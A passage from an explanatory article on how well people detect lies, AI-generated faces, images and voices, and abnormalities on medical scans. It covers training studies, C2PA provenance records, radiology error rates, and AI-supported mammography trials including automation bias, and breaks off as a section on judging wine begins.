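Another of the studies tested four individual interviewers. They questioned 44 people face to face, rated each account for detail from 0 to 10, and believed anyone who scored six or more. They correctly judged 91% of the truth-tellers and 67% of the liars, or 79% overall. That is a d′ of about 1.8, compared with 0.2 in Bond and DePaulo's review. With only 44 interviews, though, the 95% confidence interval for overall accuracy runs from about 65% to 89%.

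Simplicity alone can't explain the result, because the choice of cue also matters. When people rated videos only for how much the speaker looked away, their ratings of truths and lies differed by 0.21 standard deviations, compared with 1.73 for ratings of detail.

It is less clear that people need to ignore the other cues. Verschuere and colleagues compared people who rated detail alone with people who rated detail and three other cues before deciding. In one study, accuracy was 59% with one cue and 54% with four. In another, which also gave people an explicit decision rule, it was 66% with one cue and 59% with four. *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* (Zickfeld and Elbæk, 2025) repeated the comparison with 549 people. With an explicit rule, accuracy was 67% with one cue and 64.2% with four. Without the rule, one cue gave 62.4%, slightly worse than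 four.

All three groups in the replication scored well above the usual 54% accuracy. Detail was one of the four cues, so most of the benefit may come from directing people's attention to it, and only a little from dropping the other three. The replication had no group that judged freely, so it can't test this explanation.

The statements may also have been unusually easy to separate by detail. In Hartwig and Bond's data, the correlation between detail and lying was −0.20, equivalent to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between truths and lies. The difference was 0.96 standard deviations when trained coders counted the details in the German interviews from Verschuere and colleagues' fourth study. The rule should work less well where lies are nearly as detailed as truths.

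Verschuere and colleagues list other limits. Their liars had been told to lie, and their truth-tellers were willing and able to describe a recent event in detail. An honest person who remembers little would look like a liar under this rule. Liars with more at stake might add details to seem credible, and anyone who knows the rule could beat it the same way.

### Asking questions that expose contradictions

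An interviewer can also influence the answers they have to judge. In one method, the strategic use of evidence, the interviewer holds back what they already know and asks questions that give a liar the chance to contradict it.

Hartwig and Bond describe a 2005 experiment in which all the suspects had touched a briefcase, but only the liars had stolen a wallet from it. Some interviewers began by saying they had found the suspect's fingerprints on the briefcase. Guilty and innocent suspects both had a ready explanation, such as moving it while looking for something else, and judges couldn't tell them apart. Other interviewers didn't mention the fingerprints and asked whether the suspect had seen or touched a briefcase. Liars often said they hadn't been near it, which the interviewers knew was false.

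In 2006 Hartwig and colleagues taught the method to some of a group of 82 police trainees, each of whom interviewed one mock suspect. The trainees who had learned the method judged 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for the others. Luke and colleagues ran a similar test with 59 American law-enforcement officers in 2016, and the figures were 65% and 43%. The trained officers again did better, but accuracy was much lower, and a study with so few interviews gives only a rough estimate of the gain.

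Unlike a course on the signs of lying, this training changes what the suspect says. An interviewer who asks the right question can compare the answer with the evidence instead of guessing from the suspect's manner. Other ways of questioning seem to help less. Some interviewers try to make lying harder by asking unexpected questions or encouraging the speaker to say more. Verschuere and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that put the accuracy of this approach at 60%, or 55% after correcting for the tendency of journals to publish positive results.

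Strategic questioning requires the interviewer to have evidence and the suspect not to know what it is. In the experiments, the researchers made sure that the evidence existed and was correct. A real interviewer might rely on a mistaken witness, or question an innocent suspect who has forgotten touching the briefcase. The contradiction between the suspect's account and the evidence would then make an innocent person appear to be lying.

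Most lie-detection experiments give judges no evidence to check and no time to look for any, which Bond and DePaulo regard as an important gap. Outside the laboratory, people who describe how they discovered a lie usually say that they learned the truth from physical evidence or from someone else, and that it took days, weeks or months. They rarely say that the liar's behaviour gave it away.

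## Spotting AI-made faces, images and voices

Experiments on AI-made media resemble experiments on lies in both method and average results. People see a mixture of real photographs and images from a generator, a program that makes new images, and try to tell them apart. *As good as chance* (Diel and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers and found that people were right 55.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 49% to 62%). Accuracy averaged 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text. The audio figure is little use on its own because it rests on eight results and its interval runs from 38% to 83%.

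Accuracy reached 65% in experiments that tried to help people, for example with feedback during training, an AI system's opinion, or versions of the fakes that exaggerated their flaws. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 36 studies of still faces. Accuracy was 56.1% overall and 62.2% where researchers tried to improve detection. Both reviews compare different experiments, so easier fakes in the experiments that tried to help could account for part of the gap.

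Accuracy also varies far more around these averages than around the 54% average for detecting lies. Untrained people score anywhere from worse than guessing to almost 90%, depending on which generator made the fakes.

### Looking for longer

In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali and colleagues report an experiment that showed people images for random lengths of time. Extra seconds helped at first. The share of AI images that fooled most viewers fell from 43% at one second to 30% at five seconds, 25% at ten and 17% at 20. It was still 17% when people could look for as long as they liked, so spotting the remaining images probably required something other than more time.

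How much extra viewing time helped depended on what was wrong with the image. Some images had anatomical flaws, such as an extra finger. Others had functional flaws, meaning objects that could not work, such as a guitar with slack strings or a rucksack strap that merges into a jacket. When viewing time went from one second to unlimited, accuracy improved by 18% on images with functional flaws and by 11% on those with anatomical flaws. Functional flaws are often away from the main subject, where a quick glance misses them.

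People also seemed to look for functional flaws too rarely. When they explained why an image looked fake, 61% of their comments mentioned anatomy and only 21% mentioned function. But the researchers found functional flaws in 59% of the harder images and anatomical flaws in 51%. Training therefore has some room to help, unlike in lie detection, where people already use most of the available signs.

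Studies in which people choose their own viewing time have had conflicting results. Pavão found that slower answers were more often right. Somoray and Miller (2023), in *Providing detection strategies to improve human detection of deepfakes*, found no relationship between viewing time and accuracy (a correlation of −0.03), and they cite a 2022 experiment by Groh and colleagues in which longer viewing times were associated with lower accuracy. Because people chose their own times, none of these results shows how extra time affects accuracy.

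The choice of images matters at least as much as the viewing time. Pavão's visitors were right in only 54% of cases, compared with about 75% in the experiment by Kamali and colleagues. Pavão used a newer generator, Midjourney v7, and only pictures of single men and women, which tend to be harder to judge than busier scenes. He also ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results.

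Kamali and colleagues also hand-picked their images, choosing 450 from more than 3,000. To measure the effect of this selection, they took 39 of the chosen images, generated at least 11 more from each prompt, and showed people all of them. The hand-picked images were harder to spot than 84% of the others. Anyone who wants to deceive people can hand-pick images too, so accuracy on unselected images probably overstates how well people would spot deliberate fakes.

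### Tips, feedback and practice

*Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviewed 40 studies published up to December 2023. Offering money for correct answers had no effect, and neither did telling people how dangerous deepfakes are. Warning labels made people doubt genuine videos as well as fake ones. Written tips didn't help in two studies but did in a third, where people were also told after each answer whether they were right. Practicing with examples and seeing an AI system's prediction also helped. None of the experiments tested people again later, so the review doesn't show whether any improvement lasted.

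Three training experiments show why the results are so mixed: the one by Somoray and Miller; one by Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*; and one by Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*.

| | Somoray and Miller | Gray and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 454 volunteers | 131 typical viewers and 139 super-recognisers | 524 online participants |
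| Fakes | Videos with altered faces | Faces from one generator | Faces from five generators |
| Training | Ten written tips | Five minutes of examples and feedback | Short video, then practice questions with explanations |
| Comparison | Random groups with and without tips | Separate groups with and without training | Same people before and after |
| Result | 61% correct with tips, 60% without | Share of fakes caught: 51% against 31% for typical viewers, 64% against 41% for super-recognisers | Accuracy on single images changed by between −7 and +14 points |
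| Later test | None | None | 342 people after five months |

Somoray and Miller took their tips from the MIT Media Lab. One told people to check whether the skin on the cheeks and forehead looked too smooth or too wrinkled. The sample was large enough that the tips are unlikely to have helped by more than about four percentage points, at least for these videos. However, some volunteers posted tips in the comments under the study's advertisements, so some people in the group without tips may have read them. Both groups were overconfident. On average, people put their chance of being right about each video at 74%, but they were right 61% of the time.

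Gray and colleagues used faces from StyleGAN3, a generator published in 2021. Their training pointed out flaws such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, then gave people ten practice faces with feedback. The share of fakes that typical viewers caught rose by 20 points, but their d′ only rose from −0.49 to −0.07. The negative d′ before training means that untrained viewers called real faces fake more often than they did AI-made ones. Trained viewers did about as well as they would have by guessing.

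Training did more for the super-recognisers, people who score exceptionally well on tests of recognising faces. Their d′ rose from 0.02 to 0.74, and an unbiased judge with a d′ of 0.74 would be right about 64% of the time. In both groups, trained people caught more fakes partly because they had no response bias, whereas untrained people tended to answer "real".

Training also made people slower. Typical viewers took 3.0 seconds per face instead of 1.6, and super-recognisers took 4.3 instead of 2.2. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from looking longer rather than from knowing what to look for. A trial could separate the two effects by giving everyone the same viewing time.

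Adding more judges might have been a poor substitute for training here, since many untrained viewers probably made the same errors. Gray and colleagues cite one study in which combining several people's answers improved detection of AI faces, and another in which it gave typical viewers no advantage.

### Learning the flaws of one generator

Guo and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five generators and one of two courses. The general course covered all five generators in a five-minute video and ten practice questions. The specific course covered only the generator the person would be tested on, in a one- to three-minute video and five questions. The table gives accuracy on single images before and after each course.

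| Generator | General course | Specific course |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 57% → 68% | 58% → 68% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65% → 72% | 65% → 79% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 73% → 77% | 70% → 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88% → 81% | 89% → 97% |
| GPT-5 image generation (2025) | 75% → 76% | 82% → 94% |

The shorter course did better for every generator except StyleGAN2, where the two courses were about equal. The gap was clearest for Stable Diffusion, at 15 points, and GPT-5, at 11. For the three older generators, it was small enough to be due to chance.

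The experiment had no untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier images in the second test. Neither can easily explain the difference between the courses, because participants were randomly assigned to a course and both groups saw the same images.

The general course also made people too suspicious. After it, they were more likely to call real photographs fake when judging them alongside images from StyleGAN3, Stable Diffusion or GPT-5. The specific course did not clearly have this effect. One possible reason is that the general course taught people to look for the flaws of five generators, and ordinary photographs can also have blurred edges or plain backgrounds.

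Guo and colleagues also showed people a real face and a fake one side by side and asked them to pick the real one. Before training, accuracy on GPT-5 images rose from 75% on single images to 81% on pairs in one group, and from 82% to 89% in the other. They recommend building such comparisons into apps. But an unbiased judge who gets 75% of single images right should get about 83% of pairs right with no improvement in skill, and one who gets 82% right should get about 90%. The change in test format may therefore explain the whole gain.

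Five months later, 342 people repeated the second test without seeing the course again. None of the 20 combinations of generator, course and test format showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. The largest fall was 7.3 percentage points, from 76% to 69%, for StyleGAN2 pairs after the general course. The largest rise was 6.4 points, from 80% to 86%, for single Stable Diffusion images after the same course. The people who returned may have differed from those who dropped out. The test also reused the same images, but accuracy on a set of new images followed a similar pattern.

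So people can remember what they learned for months. However, the follow-up used the same generators as the original test, and companies that sell image generators have an incentive to fix the flaws people notice.

### Whether newer generators are harder to spot

Studies have trained people to spot morphed passport photographs, which blend two people's faces so that both can use the document. Gray and colleagues describe one study that left blurred hair and jawlines in the pictures and taught people to look for them, which helped them spot the morphs. Another study removed those flaws and taught people to look for subtler signs, such as smooth skin, but the training had no effect. Gray and colleagues expect the same with AI-made faces, and think training will help less as generators improve.

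The table above seems to contradict this, because people found images from the two newest generators the easiest to spot and those from StyleGAN2, the oldest, the hardest. This seems to be because newer generators have different flaws. Guo and colleagues examined 100 images from each generator. More than half of the StyleGAN3 faces with earrings had a mismatched pair. The GPT-5 images had no mismatched earrings and no faulty teeth, ears, glasses or clothing. But more than half the GPT-5 and Stable Diffusion faces looked too perfect, like advertising photographs, while none of the StyleGAN faces did. People notice that polish without training, but they can easily miss a mismatched earring.

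Somebody who had learned to spot StyleGAN3 faces in 2021 would therefore have found most of that knowledge useless against GPT-5. They would still have done well, because GPT-5's main flaw, its polish, happened to be obvious. The next version might not have that flaw, and whatever flaw replaces it might be harder to see. The finding is good evidence against assuming that each generator is harder to spot than the last, but much weaker evidence that people will keep up.

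Two features of the experiment may also have made viewers seem better at spotting fakes than they are. The real photographs came from the Flickr-Faces-HQ collection, and according to Gray and colleagues, StyleGAN3 learned to make faces from the same collection. Its fakes may be hard to spot partly because they resemble the real photographs in the test, while a GPT-5 portrait stands out as a different kind of picture. The researchers also used the generators' output without retouching it, and the experiments with hand-picked images suggest that careful selection would make the newer fakes harder to spot.

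The choice of images may also explain why two studies of StyleGAN3 faces disagree. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, untrained people got 65% right. The typical viewers tested by Gray and colleagues did worse than chance, but those researchers had left out any face with a hat, glasses or a hand in front of it. Glasses were among the things StyleGAN3 most often got wrong.

None of the three experiments trained people on one generator and tested them on another, which is the most important test of whether a course's benefits will last. Researchers have run this test on automated detectors. *SciFigDetect* (2026) reports that a detector trained on scientific figures made by Google's Nano Banana got 97.6% right on figures from that generator, but 28.4% on figures from a GPT model. In *REALIS* (2026), however, one generator that the detectors had never seen in training was among the easiest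 for them to catch. People may generalise better or worse than software, so anyone buying a training course should ask for results on a generator that the course didn't cover.

### Voices and video

Researchers have tested people on voices much less than on images. Listeners rated synthetic voices as less clear than human ones in 2020, but Kamali and colleagues cite a later study in which people couldn't tell 20-second recordings of AI voices from real ones. Somoray and colleagues found that people were much worse than automated detectors at spotting fake audio, possibly because audio has no visual cues. In some studies, people did better when they knew the speaker.

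Video gives people more to check, since the mouth has to match the words. In one study in that review, people caught 91% of face-swapped videos, but only 53% of those in which software had changed just the mouth to fit new speech. On one set of face videos, a crowd's average answer was right for 74% to 80% of them, about as good as the best automated detector at the time, which suggests that individual mistakes were largely noise. Seeing an AI system's prediction also raised individual accuracy from 66% to 73%. Nearly all the videos in the review were real footage with an altered face or mouth, and fully AI-generated video may have quite different flaws.

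### Checking a file's history

Instead of studying the picture, a viewer can check its provenance record, a signed history attached to the file. The best-known standard for these comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. It works roughly like this:

1. A camera or editing program computes a hash of the image, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file.
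2. The program puts the hash in a record with other details, such as the device, the time, any edits, or a statement that an AI system made the image.
3. It signs the record with a secret key.
4. The viewer's software recomputes the hash and uses a matching public key to check the signature.

If both checks succeed, the viewer knows whose key signed the image and that it hasn't changed since. The checks don't depend on visible flaws, so better generators don't make them harder. Like an investigator looking up phone records, the viewer gets new information rather than trying to get more out of the picture.

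The record is easy to lose. Guo and colleagues point out that labels can disappear when people screenshot, crop, compress or repost images. A screenshot, for example, is a new file without the original's signature. A watermark hidden in the image can survive some of this, but Kamali and colleagues warn that watermarks are also unreliable after cropping and compression. Many genuine photographs have never had a record, so a missing one is weak evidence that an image is fake.

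A valid record can also mislead. If someone displays an AI image on a good screen and photographs it with a signing camera, the record will correctly show that the camera took the picture. Someone who steals a signing key can sign anything until the owner cancels the key. Viewers also have to decide whether to trust the signer. A newspaper can deal with much of this by buying photographs only from agencies it knows and refusing any without a record, but someone scrolling through social media usually has only the picture.

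## Reading medical images

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and scans, also search pictures for small signs, but they train for years and do far better than chance. In the 1950s a Californian radiologist, L. Henry Garland, reported that experienced colleagues missed 30% of the chest X-rays that showed disease and wrongly saw disease in 2% of those that did not. With disease as the signal:

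d′ = *z*(0.70) − *z*(0.02) = 0.52 − (−2.05) ≈ 2.6

*c* = −(0.52 − 2.05) / 2 ≈ 0.77

These radiologists were much better at their task than people judging lies, who have a d′ of about 0.2. They also leaned strongly towards calling a film normal, which accounts for many of their misses. An unbiased reader with the same d′ would have missed about 10% of the diseased films, but would also have called 10% of the healthy ones diseased.

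Trained readers still miss cancers in difficult mammograms (breast X-rays). Chen, Dong and Gale (2014), in *Are abnormalities missed in the PERFORMS self-assessment scheme*, analysed three rounds of a British scheme that tests mammogram readers. About 700 readers judged 120 difficult cases in each round. On average they detected 82% of the cancers in one round, 86% in another and 93% in the third.

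### What experience improves

Radiology Business' *Studies Support Error Theory* cites a 2002 study in which specialists had a 76% higher cancer-detection rate on screening mammograms than general radiologists. Some of this gap could reflect response bias, if the specialists called back more women for further tests. The specialists may also have differed from the generalists to begin with.

In one eye-tracking experiment, 17 experts, 17 readers of intermediate skill and 16 novices searched chest X-rays containing 38 nodules, which are small round spots that can be early cancers. The table shows the share of nodules each group missed.

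| Visibility of the nodule | Novices | Intermediate | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Medium | 19% | 10% | 5% |
| Low | 53% | 39% | 34% |
| All nodules | 21% | 14% | 11% |

For nodules of medium visibility, the miss rate roughly halved with each step up in experience. For the faintest nodules, most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, and experts still missed a third. There were only ten faint nodules, so the small gap between intermediate readers and experts could be due to chance. But the pattern suggests the benefit of experience levels off sooner, and at a lower accuracy, when the signs are hard to see.

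Teaching novices to search more thoroughly does not seem to make them more accurate. Many courses teach "systematic viewing", in which students inspect the parts of the body in a fixed order. The review *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* describes an experiment in which students with this training looked at more of each chest X-ray than untrained students but interpreted the X-rays no more accurately.

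### How long radiologists need to look

Radiologists learn a surprising amount from a glance. In 1975 Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed radiologists chest X-rays for a fifth of a second. *Finding cancer in mammograms* reports that the radiologists could detect an abnormality with 70% accuracy. Kundel and colleagues later found that experts' eyes land on 67% of breast cancers within a second of seeing the mammogram.

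Longer viewing still helps a great deal. *Lung lesions* compared several viewing times while holding the false-alarm rate at 20%, so that a change in response bias would not look like an improvement. Between a quarter of a second and unlimited viewing time, detection rose from 30% to 74% for subtle cancers and from 70% to 98% for obvious ones. The corresponding d′ values rose from about 0.3 to 1.5 for subtle cancers and from 1.4 to 2.9 for obvious ones.

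Readers therefore missed 26% of the subtle cancers even with unlimited time. The detection rate rose with viewing time for both subtle and obvious cancers, but it levelled off much lower for the subtle ones. The gap between the two kinds was wider at one second than at four, so subtle cancers also take longer to find.

Making radiologists read scans faster than they normally do harms their accuracy. In a pilot experiment at a teaching hospital, five radiologists each read 12 abdominal CT scans at their normal speed and 12 others of similar difficulty at twice that speed. (A CT scan is a stack of X-ray slices through the body.) The scans each radiologist read at each speed were chosen at random. The radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 scans (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at double speed.

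The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 3 to 30 percentage points, so the harm could be modest or severe. In Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, two radiologists, Muroff and Berlin, give a general warning that many studies of reading speed rely on few radiologists and few cases. They accept small pilots as long as nobody generalises from them to all radiology. The experiment does not show whether radiologists would find more by working at half their normal speed.

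In another experiment, trainee radiologists searched chest images for nodules for 15 seconds and then looked at the same images again. The second look alone did not improve their performance. In a separate session, the researchers used eye-tracking data to circle every place where the trainee's gaze had rested for more than a second in total. With the circles, performance improved by 16%, and the trainees found more real nodules without raising more false alarms.

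### Nodules that readers look at and still miss

The circles worked because readers often look straight at a nodule and fail to report it. Kundel's classification divides misses into three kinds:

- Search: the reader's eyes never come close to the nodule.
- Recognition: the reader looks at it too briefly to recognise it.
- Decision: the reader looks at it for long enough to recognise it, but dismisses it.

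*Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning* (Carmody, Nodine and Kundel, 1981) found that readers had looked directly at 70% of the nodules they missed. In another study of chest images, the average gaze on a missed lesion lasted more than three times the minimum that researchers associate with detection.

More viewing time could fix a search miss, because the reader might eventually reach the right spot. It is less likely to fix a decision miss, in which the reader has already examined the nodule and mistaken it for a blood vessel or a rib. The line between recognition and decision misses is rough, though, because researchers infer what a reader was thinking from how long the reader looked. According to *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of lung cancer studies, researchers generally treat a longer look as a sign of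 less confidence.

In the experiment with 38 nodules, novices never looked at about 9% of the nodules, compared with 2% for experts. Novices looked at and dismissed 6%, compared with 5% for experts. If the difference between the groups reflects experience, then experience mainly reduces search misses, and extra time is least likely to prevent the misses that remain.

Looking at more of a single chest X-ray seems to do little to help readers find nodules. The same review describes a comparison between human readers and a computer program that scanned images at random. For the first ten seconds, both covered about the same amount of the image and found nodules about equally well. After that, the humans covered more, but this had no significant effect on how many nodules they found.

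CT scans give radiologists far more to look at than chest X-rays do. Diagnostic Imaging reports an experiment in which radiologists spent an average of three minutes and 16 seconds on each scan and searched only 27% of the lung tissue. Individual radiologists found between 30% and 73% of the 157 nodules, and those who searched more of the lung tended to find more. Radiologists also missed nodules that came within their field of view. The least successful reported 47% of these and the most successful 83%. More time per scan might therefore help with CT, though it would do little for a chest X-ray, as long as radiologists spend it on tissue they haven't yet searched.

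### Whether error rates have changed since 1949

Radiologists often say that their error rate has not changed since Garland's first paper on the subject in 1949. Health Imaging's *Error rates in radiology have not changed in 75 years* and RSNA's *Human Factors Drive Radiology Error Rates* both report this view from Michael Bruno, a radiologist at Penn State University. Bruno argues that the cause must be human, because imaging technology has changed greatly while human eyes and brains have not. If that is right, 75 years of better equipment and training have not reduced the error rate, which would make radiology a striking example of a plateau.

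The often-repeated figure of 30% measures different things in different studies. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) collects examples, some of which appear below with Garland's.

| Material | What researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays showing disease (Garland) | Diseased films that readers missed | 30% |
| X-rays of the bowel, 1990 and 1994 | Visible lesions that the average reader missed | 30% |
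| Lung cancers on chest X-rays, 1999 | Missed diagnoses | 19% |
| Earlier chest X-rays of people later found to have lung cancer, 1981 | Visible tumours that nobody had reported | 40% |
| Abdominal and pelvic CT, 2010 | Major disagreements with a colleague | 26% |
| The same CT scans | Major disagreements with one's own earlier reading | 32% |
| Emergency X-rays, 1999 | Estimated errors per reader | 3–6% |
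| Everyday practice | Errors among all reports | 3–5% |

Accounts of Garland's result differ. *Let us talk about mistakes* describes it as a 30% rate of disagreement between readers, not a 30% rate of missed disease. These are different measures, because when two readers disagree, one of them may be right.

The choice of denominator matters just as much, as Shore explains in *In the Literature* (2007). Garland himself gave the example of 100 films, 10 of which show disease. A reader who misses three of those ten and sees disease in two of the healthy films has made five mistakes in 100 films, an error rate of 5%, but has also missed 30% of the films that show disease. The 30% error rate from test sets and the 3–5% from everyday practice could therefore describe equally good readers.

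Hindsight can also affect what counts as a miss. Brady describes a 1993 study of women with breast cancer whose earlier mammograms had been reported as clear. Reviewers who did not know about the cancer saw signs of it in 41% of the old images, while reviewers who knew saw signs in 75%.

The cases have changed too. Maskell writes in *The practice of radiology needs to change* that an examination once consisted of a few images and can now run to thousands. If radiologists now look for smaller tumours in larger scans and still miss about 30%, they may have improved a great deal. To find out, someone would have to give today's radiologists films as hard as Garland's and count the same kinds of mistakes. The studies people usually cite show that errors have remained common, but they don't show that accuracy has stayed the same.

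### Rare, additional and unexpected findings

Three other causes of misses depend on what the reader expects to see, and extra time may do little about them.

Readers miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had reported this effect in laboratory searches in 2005, and *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* tested it in a working breast clinic. The researchers slipped test cases into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. The added cases raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the radiologists reported noticing. Six of them also read cases in a test session where cancer was common. The radiologists missed a larger share of cancers in the clinic than in the test session.

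A shift in response bias would produce this result without any loss of skill. Suppose a reader with a d′ of 2.5 screens 1,000 women, three of whom have cancer. If she calls back 10% of the healthy women, she will catch 89% of cancers on average and raise about 100 false alarms. If she calls back only 1%, she will raise about ten false alarms but catch just 57% of cancers. A reader who finds that almost every ambiguous shadow is harmless will naturally drift towards the stricter threshold, and giving her longer to look would not reverse that drift.

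Expecting more disease may not always change how accurately people read images. In eye-tracking studies of lung nodules, readers who expected more disease took 2.3 seconds longer to decide, but their expectations did not directly affect their accuracy. Still, a test set in which half the cases are abnormal may overstate how well the same readers do in practice. A check on AI outputs could have the same problem if serious faults are common in the test but rare in real use.

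Readers also tend to stop looking once they have found something, a habit that radiologists call "satisfaction of search". A longer time limit won't help a reader who has already stopped. In one experiment, readers reported 75% of abnormalities when an examination contained one or two, but only 41% when it contained three or more. Brady cites a 2014 analysis of 1,269 errors at a US Army medical centre that attributed 22% to this habit. In one of Brady's own examples, the radiologist reading a CT scan reported cancer that had spread to the lungs but missed another tumour in the pancreas.

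The third cause is that people miss things they are not looking for. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe inserted a picture of a gorilla into five slices of a lung CT scan and asked expert radiologists to search for nodules. According to Health Imaging, 83% of them, including Bruno, failed to see the gorilla. A gorilla is not a real medical finding, so this result is weak evidence of how often radiologists overlook disease. But in the analysis of 1,269 errors, 7% involved real findings that were visible outside the area of interest, often on the first or last image of a scan.

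### A second reader

If some misses are random slips, another person reading the same film should catch many of them. Evidence of such slips predates Garland. *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (Yerushalmy, 1947) describes five experts who looked for tuberculosis on 1,256 chest X-rays. One expert called 50 of them positive and another called 100. One of the five read the films twice, a few months apart, and the first time he missed 22% of those he called positive the second time.

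Yerushalmy had no ground truth, so he counted a film as positive if at least three of the five experts had independently called it positive. This removes much of the random error in individual readings but leaves any errors the experts shared.

A second reader adds less when both readers tend to miss the same films. Suppose each reader misses 30% of diseased films, and a film counts as positive if either reader flags it. If their misses are independent, both readers will miss only 9% of diseased films (0.3 × 0.3). But suppose half the diseased films are easy, with each reader missing 10%, and half are hard, with each missing 50%. Each reader still misses 30% overall, but even if their misses are independent within each group, both will miss 13%, because both are more likely to miss the hard films.

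False alarms nearly double in both cases, to about 4%. Even so, d′ rises from 2.6 for one reader to between 2.9 and 3.1 for the pair, so the second reader improves discrimination as well as making the pair more likely to flag a scan. Clinics can limit the extra false alarms by having the readers discuss their disagreements. In one 1996 study, double reading with such discussion raised the breast cancer detection rate by 13%.

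A second reader is worth adding only if they read the images independently. Radiologists who see a colleague's report before they look at the images are more likely to repeat its mistakes, and 6% of the errors in the US Army analysis came from relying uncritically on an earlier report. Bruno recommends that the two readers not discuss the examination until both have finished.

Background information about the patient can also help, though perhaps not by much. Brady cites a 1997 study in which five experienced radiologists averaged 77% accuracy without it and 80% when they read the same X-rays with it five months later. All five read the X-rays without the information first, so practice may account for some of the gain.

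### AI-supported screening

In 1998, US regulators approved the first software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms. Early studies suggested that it helped, but a 2011 study of more than 1.6 million mammograms found that it increased false alarms without significantly improving cancer detection.

Newer systems have done better. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Mammograms that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those that scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists could see what the software had found.

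Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of the last screening.

| | Double reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
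| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| d′ | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. So accuracy rose while people put in less effort. But the trial both sent riskier mammograms to two readers and showed radiologists what the software had found, so it can't establish how much each change contributed to the improvement.

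The 12% reduction in interval cancers that headlines have often credited to AI was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was not much worse than double reading, with a 20% increase in interval cancers as the limit, and the result was within that limit.

Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening, and only a little from having fewer interval cancers appear afterwards. The published rates imply that radiologists found about 340 cancers at screening with AI and 260 without it, while interval cancers numbered about 82 with AI and 93 without. Some of the roughly 80 extra cancers found at screening might have caused no symptoms for many years, or ever. But sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for those that had yet to spread into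 surrounding tissue, which suggests that the AI was not just picking up the least dangerous ones.

A larger trial is now under way in England. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) says it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

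### When the AI is wrong

A good average result can hide harm in the cases where the AI is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this by asking 27 radiologists to place each mammogram in a standard category of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

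| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but it more than doubled accuracy when the suggestion was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of those cases right. The published summary gives no results for reading without suggestions, so it doesn't show how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway.

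A smaller experiment from July 2026 does make that comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that a team led by Yan Chen had ten readers judge 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at these cases slightly less intensively.

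False alarms from the AI did not mislead readers in the same way. On healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Readers can examine a marked spot and reject the mark. When the AI misses a cancer, they have no mark to check and may be reassured by its absence.

These results are compatible with MASAI. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in Chen's test set, probably a far larger share than it would miss in normal screening. If an AI system missed 10% of cancers, and its failure to flag them cut readers' sensitivity on those cancers by 32 percentage points, overall sensitivity would fall by about three points. Better detection of the other 90% could easily make up for that.

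However, the way MASAI divided the work could make such misses harder to catch. When the software overlooks a cancer, it gives the mammogram a low score, so only one radiologist reads it instead of two, and that radiologist sees no warning. A clinic that adopts this system could send a random sample of low-scoring mammograms to a second radiologist who hasn't seen the score, and count how many cancers the first one missed.

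## Judging wine

A gold medal for wine reflects the judges' opinion of its quality, which no laboratory test can check the way a biopsy can eventually check a radiologist's diagnosis. Researchers can still measure whether judges agree with each other, and whether a judge who unknowingly tastes the same wine twice gives it the same score.

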